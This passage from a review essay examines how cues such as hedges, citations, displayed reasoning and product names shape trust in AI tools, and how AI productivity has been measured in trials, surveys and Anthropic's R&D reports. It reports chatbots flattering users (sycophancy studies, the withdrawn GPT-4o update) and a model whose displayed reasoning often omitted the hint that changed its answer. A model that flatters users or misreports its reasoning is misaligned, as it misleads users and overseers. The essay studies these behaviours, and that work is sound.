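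The hedges were random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because so many answers were wrong that extra suspicion was useful. With a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers. A hedge is more useful when it reflects the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that matching the wording to that estimate would make users noticeably better at spotting wrong answers.

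### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. It can make the model seem more capable because people tend to think well of an adviser who shares their opinion. With human advisers this is often reasonable, since two lawyers who reach the same view independently are more likely to be right than one. A chatbot that has already read the user's opinion has not reached its view independently, so its agreement is much weaker evidence that the user is right.

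Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the effect of chatbot sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not. Those who used the agreeable version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also gave it 8 per cent higher "performance trust". This score combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the chatbot was, though taking someone's side in a quarrel is little evidence of being meticulous.

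The comparison had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. One chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite of all three, according to an earlier version of the paper that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people trusting the second chatbot less because it told them they had behaved badly. The experiments were also limited to personal conflicts, where there is often no way to check who was right.

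Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied tasks closer to office work. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet on tasks with a correct answer, people who used it made modestly smaller errors than people who decided alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. On average, the chatbot also moved people away from their initial leaning, whereas 82 per cent of 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that it would push them further towards it.

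The experiment also included a version instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning. This version reduced errors less than the ordinary one, although the difference was not always statistically significant, and raised users' certainty more. The extra agreement thus widened the gap between how sure people were and how well they did. Participants also rated the more agreeable version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale.

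Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, discuss the two studies together and call for direct comparisons. The studies conflict partly because Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable adviser with a hostile one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable adviser with none. A sycophantic chatbot can easily be better than no help, and users can still trust it more than they should. The type of question matters too. A model can be polite about a user's estimate of a tax bill and still explain how the tax bands work, which will reduce the error. A lawyer who asks whether her litigation strategy is sound is closer to the participants who asked about a quarrel, because she may get mostly agreement.

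### Citations, formatting and displayed reasoning

Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "expert mimicry" for features that resemble a specialist's work, such as citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing. A human author's citation suggests that the author has read the source and expects someone to check it. A model can produce a citation when neither is true, and a reader who never opens the source cannot tell the difference.

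*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in a commercial chatbot's answers. The researchers showed participants answers with no citations, one or five. Participants trusted the answers more when there were citations, even when the researchers had attached them at random. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to look, so the more suspicious ones may have looked more often. The result for random citations does not have this problem, and it is a clear example of a cue that raises trust without any gain in accuracy.

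Professional formatting probably works in a similar way, though these experiments did not test it. Most offices leave formatting until last, so a report with a contents page, numbered headings and tidy charts has usually been through several drafts and a colleague's review. Readers have learned to associate that look with checking, but an agent can produce it in a first draft.

Many tools also display "reasoning", text that a model generates before its final answer. Generating this text often improves accuracy, especially in mathematics and programming, whether or not the user can see it. LaCroix and colleagues trace how the label spread. The paper that made "chain-of-thought" prompting popular left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title stated without qualification that the method elicits reasoning. Later products turned the idea into a setting users can switch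 on, with names such as "thinking".

A user who watches the reasoning steps appear may take them for a record of how the tool reached its answer, and may feel that she has checked the answer by following along. That record can be incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's displayed reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The steps can still help a professional who examines them for errors, since a wrong assumption is easier to find when it is written out. For someone who only skims them, they are mostly a long explanation, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises users' confidence.

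### Names, job titles and the open text box

Companies give agents human first names and sell them as engineers, analysts or sales representatives. A job title encourages buyers to judge a tool as they would a person. Someone who thinks of a tool as an "AI paralegal" may assume it will notice a missing page and ask about it, even if the company never tested whether it does.

The argument that human-like language inflates trust is plausible, but experiments support it less than its proponents might expect. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some written in human-like terms and others without them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms, though the effect varied with the type of product. The study tested only written descriptions, so it cannot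 rule out that a name and a voice affect trust more over months of use. It does suggest that the National Advertising Division was wise to judge the Copilot name by what the products could do, without assuming that any particular name inflates trust.

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 804 people, making an AI reply sound like a close friend rather than a machine did not significantly change how far it shifted people's judgment of who was in the right. In another of their experiments, 801 people read identical AI-written replies labeled as coming from either a person or an AI system. They rated the supposed person higher for capability and much higher for integrity, but the label made no significant difference to how much the advice swayed them.

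The text box is the plainest cue. Older office software listed what it could do in its menus, and a missing or greyed-out command showed a limit. A chatbot's text box accepts both a question about Portuguese employment law and a request to fix a typing error, and the replies look much the same. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth can create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides weaknesses in particular subjects. They base this on a review of other work, and none of the experiments described here isolates the text box's effect. The claim also needs more care now than when chatbots were new, because the best models of 2026 are competent across an enormous range of subjects. Someone who expects a sensible answer to a question in a new field will usually get one. The harm comes from the exceptions, which look the same on the screen.

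### Changing only the description

All these cues change the product, so people's expectations are hard to separate from their experience of it. Several experiments have avoided this problem by keeping the system the same and changing only what people heard about it.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), by Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, applies the medical idea of a placebo to AI. In two word-puzzle experiments, with 369 and 100 people, the researchers told participants that an AI would adapt the puzzles to help them. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and they kept that belief after finishing the puzzles. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is a correlation, and good puzzle-solvers may have expected more of themselves.

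Kloft, Welsch and colleagues then tried to lower expectations. Their 2024 paper takes its title from a participant's remark, *"AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same"*. Participants had to tell letters apart on a screen. The researchers told some that an AI would improve their performance and others that it would make it worse, though there was again no AI. Both groups expected to do well with it, and a second study confirmed that the negative description hardly changed expectations. Participants also did slightly better when they thought an AI was running. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed this placebo effect to people gathering more information before they answered.

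In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then let them talk to it. People who thought it cared about them rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Of those who heard that the chatbot was caring, 88 per cent came to see it that way, while only 44 per cent of those who heard that it was manipulative believed it. The description mattered more for a chatbot that ran on GPT-3 than for a simple rule-based one, perhaps because the rule-based one gave people less that they could interpret as caring.

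These experiments make a good case that a message alone can change what people expect of an AI system, and that praise changes expectations more than warnings do. The findings apply only partly to professionals, because participants had no money or reputation at stake, used the system briefly and had little means of checking it. An accountant who uses a tool every day sees it fail, and a year of failures should affect expectations more than a sentence on a website. The findings apply better at the moment of purchase, in the first weeks of use, and in work where failures stay hidden. A lawyer whose tool has missed a clause, like a participant solving puzzles with a sham AI, may get no sign that something is wrong.

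Experience with AI tools may not correct everyone's expectations equally. Riva and colleagues describe an evaluation in which professionals worked with AI agents on tasks from their occupations, in 386 sessions. Trust in the agents rose more among the less skilled workers after use. Riva and colleagues suggest that trust may grow fastest where it is least accurate, but nobody has yet tested this. Alternatively, the less skilled workers may have had more to gain from the agents and noticed.

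### Generalising from one correct answer

Users also form expectations from what a tool gets right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, examines how they do this. The researchers showed people a question that a model or a person had answered, along with whether the answer was right, and asked whether the same model or person would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 subjects and tasks from two benchmarks. The judgments followed regular patterns that a computer program could learn to predict. The paper uses the term "human generalization function" for the way people's beliefs about answers they have not seen depend on the answers they have seen.

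People learned from other people that skill at one task suggests skill at related ones, which can mislead them when they judge a tool. Suppose a lawyer sees a tool answer a difficult question about contract law correctly and wants to know whether it can also calculate filing deadlines. Suppose too that among 100 trainees, 60 can calculate deadlines reliably, 50 can answer the contract question, and 45 of those 50 can do both. If a trainee gets the contract question right, the lawyer can raise her estimate for deadlines from 60 per cent to 90. But if the tool gets 60 per cent of deadlines right however well it does on contract law, the same reasoning makes her estimate 30 percentage points too high.

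Whether this matters depends on the cost of a mistake. Say that each correct deadline saves her $50 of work and each wrong one costs $200 to put right. Delegating pays if the tool is right more than 80 per cent of the time:

- what she expects: 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $200 = a gain of $25 per deadline
- what she gets: 0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $200 = a loss of $50 per deadline

A weaker tool would have failed the contract question. She would have lowered her estimate, kept the deadlines for herself and lost nothing. The stronger tool costs her money because its success on a hard question persuaded her to use it for something it does badly. (All the figures are invented.)

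Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. When they assumed that mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. They calculated those choices from people's stated beliefs and did not observe anyone delegating real work. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a model that improves at deadlines will make the lawyer's inference correct. But the same result can recur with any tool whose abilities are less closely related than a person's. Users can also underestimate a tool. People in the study changed their minds more after a wrong answer than after a right one, so a user who sees a tool miscount the letters in a word may wrongly conclude that it cannot analyse a contract.

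### Accuracy warnings

Most AI products carry a line of small print such as "AI can make mistakes", often with advice to check important information. The statement is true, but it appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check.

The game that Zhou and colleagues designed shows the limit of general warnings. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero, as would one who never did. A general warning could move a player from always relying on Marvin to never doing so without changing the score. Players scored well only by using differences in the answers' wording to decide which ones to rely on.

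A general warning can still be useful if it lowers a user's overall confidence enough to change a decision. The lawyer in the first section's example skipped a second reading because she estimated that her contract tool got 95 clauses in 100 right, above the break-even point of 92. A warning that lowered her estimate to 90 would have changed her decision for the better, but one that lowered it only to 93 would have had no effect on it.

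Small-print disclaimers probably do little to change what users expect of an AI or how much its advice influences them. Kloft and colleagues told participants that an AI would harm their performance, and expectations stayed high. Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI-written lowered people's ratings of it but not its influence. Neither team tested the disclaimer under a chat window, which is less prominent than either message and which regular users have seen thousands of times. The hedges that worked in Kim and colleagues' study appeared within particular answers, where readers could hardly miss them. Interface changes that make people stop and check are a stronger measure, but they have their own drawbacks.

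A warning that was too mild for a chatbot in 2023 may be about right for its successor in 2026, or too strong for some of the successor's tasks. A user who has seen the warning under hundreds of correct answers has some reason to ignore it. A more informative warning would give the task and the error rate, for example that the tool missed 15 of 100 problem clauses in a test on shipping contracts.

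### Persuasion and side effects

Some of these cues are deliberate persuasion. Air AI's video about the "average rep" was meant to make buyers expect a replacement for staff, and a company that calls its product an "engineer" chose the word for what it suggests. Others are side effects of making a tool pleasant to use. People prefer clear prose, so developers have little reason to build a tool that writes badly whenever it is unsure.

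Confident wording seems to be mostly a side effect of training. One round of training rewards answers that people would rate highly, and the scores commonly come from a "reward model" that has learned from people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues tested one such reward model from an open project. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The people whose ratings were used to train it had also chosen doubtful answers less often than plain ones. A language model trained this way will learn to leave out expressions of doubt, even if nobody at the company wants it to sound overconfident.

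Sycophancy can arise in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Such an effect starts by accident, but a company that knowingly keeps it because customers stay longer has made a choice. Cheng and colleagues fear that many companies will keep it, because participants in their study preferred the agreeable chatbot, which gives developers little reason to change it.

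Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence is more reassuring. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but those released since 2024 showed no clear increase in sycophancy. The study participants' slight preference for the less agreeable version also suggests that extra flattery stops appealing to users beyond a certain point. But it gives no reason to expect companies to reduce flattery below the level users like best, which may still be higher than the level at which users judge the tool correctly.

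## Felt productivity and measured productivity

People who use an AI tool every day can also misjudge how much time it saves them. A programmer who finishes a job with AI doesn't repeat it without AI, so she has to guess how long it would have taken. Researchers can avoid relying on such guesses by randomly assigning jobs to be done with or without AI and comparing the times. METR knew of only one study, its own, that had collected both estimated and measured time savings from the same people.

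### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

METR ran that trial with the AI tools of February to June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI.

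They earned $150 an hour and completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models at the time.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures mean:

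- expected beforehand: 76 minutes
- estimated afterwards: 80 minutes
- measured: 119 minutes

The programmer believes she has saved 20 minutes when she has lost 19, a perception gap of 39 minutes.

The trial had only 16 programmers, so its measurement is rough. The confidence interval, or range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time with AI, which is 102 to 139 minutes for a job that takes 100 minutes without it. At the lower end, AI added almost no time. But even 102 minutes is 22 more than the programmers estimated, so the trial is stronger evidence that they overestimated AI's benefit than that AI slowed them down.

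The programmers could tell long jobs from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. Outside experts who were given a description of the trial were even further off. The 34 economists predicted time savings of 39 per cent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown among 21 features of the trial and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its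 code.

None of this fully explains why the work felt faster. Some programmers said it took less effort with AI, which may have made the time seem shorter, but the trial did not test this.

Inexperience with Cursor does not clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44 per cent of the programmers had used it before, but AI slowed that group by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Someone with several hundred hours of practice might still have done better. The programmers may also have done more work when they had AI, because they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of predicted work. The extra lines may have been useful tests, in which case the trial measured the time they took but not their benefit, or they may have been padding that contributed to the slowdown.

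The study's main limitation is its choice of programmers. Few people know their employer's software as well as these 16 knew their projects, and the researchers wrote that AI might greatly speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. Some readers still applied the result to programmers in general. One commenter on a participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, concluded that AI was more likely to slow programmers down than speed them up, except for "the most incompetent programmers working on the most standard cookie-cutter tasks".

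### The follow-up trial

The 2025 slowdown does not describe current tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code. In February, METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the newcomers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone cannot rule out that AI made no difference.

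METR thinks its trial results probably understate the benefit of AI, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the jobs where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six would take 95 minutes each and four would take 30, so she would save 31 per cent of her time overall (690 minutes instead of 1,000). If she leaves the last four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

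Other problems made the data harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran an agent in the background while working on something else found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

The programmers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they valued it, but is weak evidence that it made them faster. Most users of Cursor in the first trial also kept using it. METR's conclusion that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 also rests on conversations with participants, and METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, but that pilot cannot show how either model compares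 with working by hand.

### Speed and value

While redesigning its trials, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders. It published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

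Measures of speed compare the time a person's tasks take with AI to the time the same tasks would have taken without it. Measures of value compare what the person's whole output is worth with and without AI. The two differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

Suppose a researcher works eight hours with AI. She spends six of them on analysis, which AI makes twice as fast, so she does what would have taken 12 hours by hand. In the other two, she has an agent build an interactive dashboard for her data. It would also have taken 12 hours by hand, but it is worth only as much to her project as four hours of analysis done by hand. (The figures are invented.)

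- speed: (12 + 12) ÷ 8 = 3 times
- value: (12 + 4) ÷ 8 = 2 times

Suppose a worker uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 12 hours by hand, but she would never have built it without AI. A measure of speed then counts hours saved that she would not have spent. A company that asks its users about speed will therefore tend to get a bigger number than one that asks about value, even if everybody answers honestly. The value figure can be the bigger one when AI makes it possible to do a valuable task that nobody could have done before.

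The survey is better evidence of what technical workers believe than of what AI does for them. METR found many respondents through GitHub, X and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, though its 16 programmers were a very different group.

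METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they knew about the first trial and corrected their answers, though they may have overcorrected or been doing different work. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought a third respondent did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that the gain was probably better described as speed or volume than as value.

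### From code to finished software

Researchers can also count what people produce instead of relying on their estimates, but the measured gain then depends on what gets counted. Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They bundle commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and add to the software, and eventually publish a new version, called a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared people who had adopted AI with similar people one year earlier.

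The table gives their estimates for programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A programmer who feels several times as productive may in fact be writing that much more code, but still release only 30 per cent more software. Demirer says in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that programmers report doing in minutes "what used to take an entire day".

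The researchers attribute the shrinking gain to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, finished output Y depends on code C and human review R:

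Y = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

When C and R both equal 1, Y also equals 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because review becomes the bottleneck. Doubling both code and review would double Y. A firm with a queue of unreviewed changes may therefore gain more from faster review than from a better coding agent.

Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

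In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied data on 718 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its programmers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. The increase in completed work items was small and not statistically significant, but it could have been as high as 12 per cent, so the result does not show that agents added nothing. Larger work items could have hidden a real gain, but their average size had not increased. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes, which suggests that review was the bottleneck.

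In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI was associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

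Developers can meet a target for the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The size of AI's effect is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

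Each reviewer at the company had to handle twice as many changes. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss faults that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

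The gain was also concentrated in newer code, with AI adoption raising output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. This fits Becker and colleagues' suggestion that the size and age of projects partly explained the 2025 slowdown. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as close to the best a firm could expect, not as typical.

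### Office work outside software

Microsoft advertised Copilot using people's reports of how productive they felt, and much of the evidence from other offices is also self-reported. In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. There was no comparison group, so the figure depends on users' guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

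The UK's Department for Business and Trade studied 1,000 Copilot licences, observing some people at work as well as asking for their opinions. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without it, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised its productivity, but it had collected little data on productivity. The observed groups were also small, and Microsoft has changed Copilot a great deal since 2024.

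A much larger study used software records instead of self-reports. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton randomly gave Copilot to some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week in the second half of the six-month trial, and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. The saved time benefits workers but may never appear in their employers' output figures.

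Gains can be much larger on single, well-defined tasks. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave short writing assignments to 453 professionals, such as marketers and consultants, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 per cent less time, and independent evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher. In a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students with AI were 34 to 140 per cent more productive on most of the legal assignments.

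These tasks came with complete instructions and ended when the participant handed in a document. A lawyer at a firm also has to get facts from the client, wait for the other side and have a partner approve the draft, so a memo written in half the time may still reach the client on the same day as before. All these trials tested chat assistants from 2025 or earlier, so they do not measure how much time the agents of late 2026 save.

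### AI companies' claims about their own work

AI companies should provide the best evidence of how much AI can raise productivity, because they have the best tools, expert users and detailed records. They also have reasons to choose flattering numbers. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four. In April the company said AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Both statements can be true, because faster staff do not speed up research in proportion.

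Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through a similar case with Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not help with anything else. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output then grows by the increase in code raised to the power of that share:

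8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The company's research speed depends on computing power as well as labour. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as another researcher estimates, an eightfold rise in code that brings a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make the company's research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

The calculation treats every line of code as equally useful. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same job when they could use AI. If the same applied at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for a researcher would fall to roughly two times. People may also write code they barely need because writing it has become easy. But AI probably helps with tasks other than coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa's best guess was about 2.5 times, and he noted that colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

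In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, because of its size and wording and because people find it hard to judge their own speed.

Anthropic's August report had the opposite problem. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A doubling is also a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to avoid overstating its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR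 judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July.

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of benchmark results were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

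METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But the measure covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and a benchmark index that rises twice as fast does not mean that each researcher does twice as much. News reports left out some of these limits. The summary of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

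In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR took no payment and could publish its main conclusions, which makes them more credible than Anthropic's own figures, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgment of it.

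Some specialists had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Such scepticism would have been right about programmers in early 2025, but it was probably too strong for Anthropic 18 months later.

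OpenAI was more cautious in September. It said its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either because research has many other bottlenecks.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in model capability, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google's recent gains. Both statements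 could be true if progress is getting harder, because a company might then need more help from AI to keep the same pace.

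## How professionals judge the tools they were promised

Few employers have an internal index like Google's or the money for a trial like METR's, so most professionals judge generative tools by using them. Unlike timed trials, interviews can reveal why a lawyer rewrites a draft or a doctor ignores a suggestion. But they are a poor guide to how often a tool fails, because samples are small, participants volunteer, and researchers seldom check what participants say against the work they did.

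### Output that misses the context

Moss and colleagues chose their 15 interviewees from 235 volunteers in the United States and Canada, favouring people who used AI often. Several of the researchers did the work at the chip maker Intel. A radiologist told them that Google's Gemini had sometimes, though not often, suggested children's and uterine diseases when his patient was a middle-aged man. Its suggestions usually improved once he pointed this out, and he then looked them up in specialist references. A research analyst who wanted a list of doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine got physicists with the title "Dr". After a biologist told ChatGPT that a technique suited an experiment, it kept recommending that technique when he asked for alternatives.

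The participants had learned which tasks to give the tools. A physician pasted in 20 or 30 pages of hospital notes to get a timeline of a patient's stay. The accountant had AI explain familiar topics to find better ways of teaching them. The legal manager edited every draft into his own style. In most of these tasks, either the user could easily spot a mistake or there was no single right answer.

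The researchers marked 28 interview passages where the output had suited the person's context and ten where the tool had caused trouble. These counts suggest a group that was mostly satisfied and had specific complaints, though they don't measure how often the tools succeeded. The sample did not include people who had tried AI and given up.

Chen, Knearem and Li (2025), in *The GenUI Study*, gave 37 colleagues at a large software company a tool that turns written descriptions and sketches into screen designs. They were 11 interface designers, seven user researchers, seven product managers and 12 software engineers. In the autumn of 2024, each spent at least two hours over a week on an imaginary app for short mindful breaks, kept a journal and then gave an interview.

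The professionals found the tool good for a first draft but frustrating after that. It often did not follow specific instructions and changed style from one screen to the next, and some people had to repeat in every request that the app was for phones. One user researcher called it "useful when not knowing what I want" and much less useful when she knew exactly what she wanted. An engineer disliked how finished the drafts looked because this discouraged starting again.

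Opinions also varied by job. Engineers, product managers and researchers liked being able to mock up a screen without waiting for a designer. One designer, however, could build a screen faster by hand, and another thought the tool should serve "designers last". Non-designers had more to gain from the tool, but they may have noticed fewer of its faults. Participants complained that the tool would lack information about their company's products. The study could not test this complaint fairly because company rules barred participants from using real work material.

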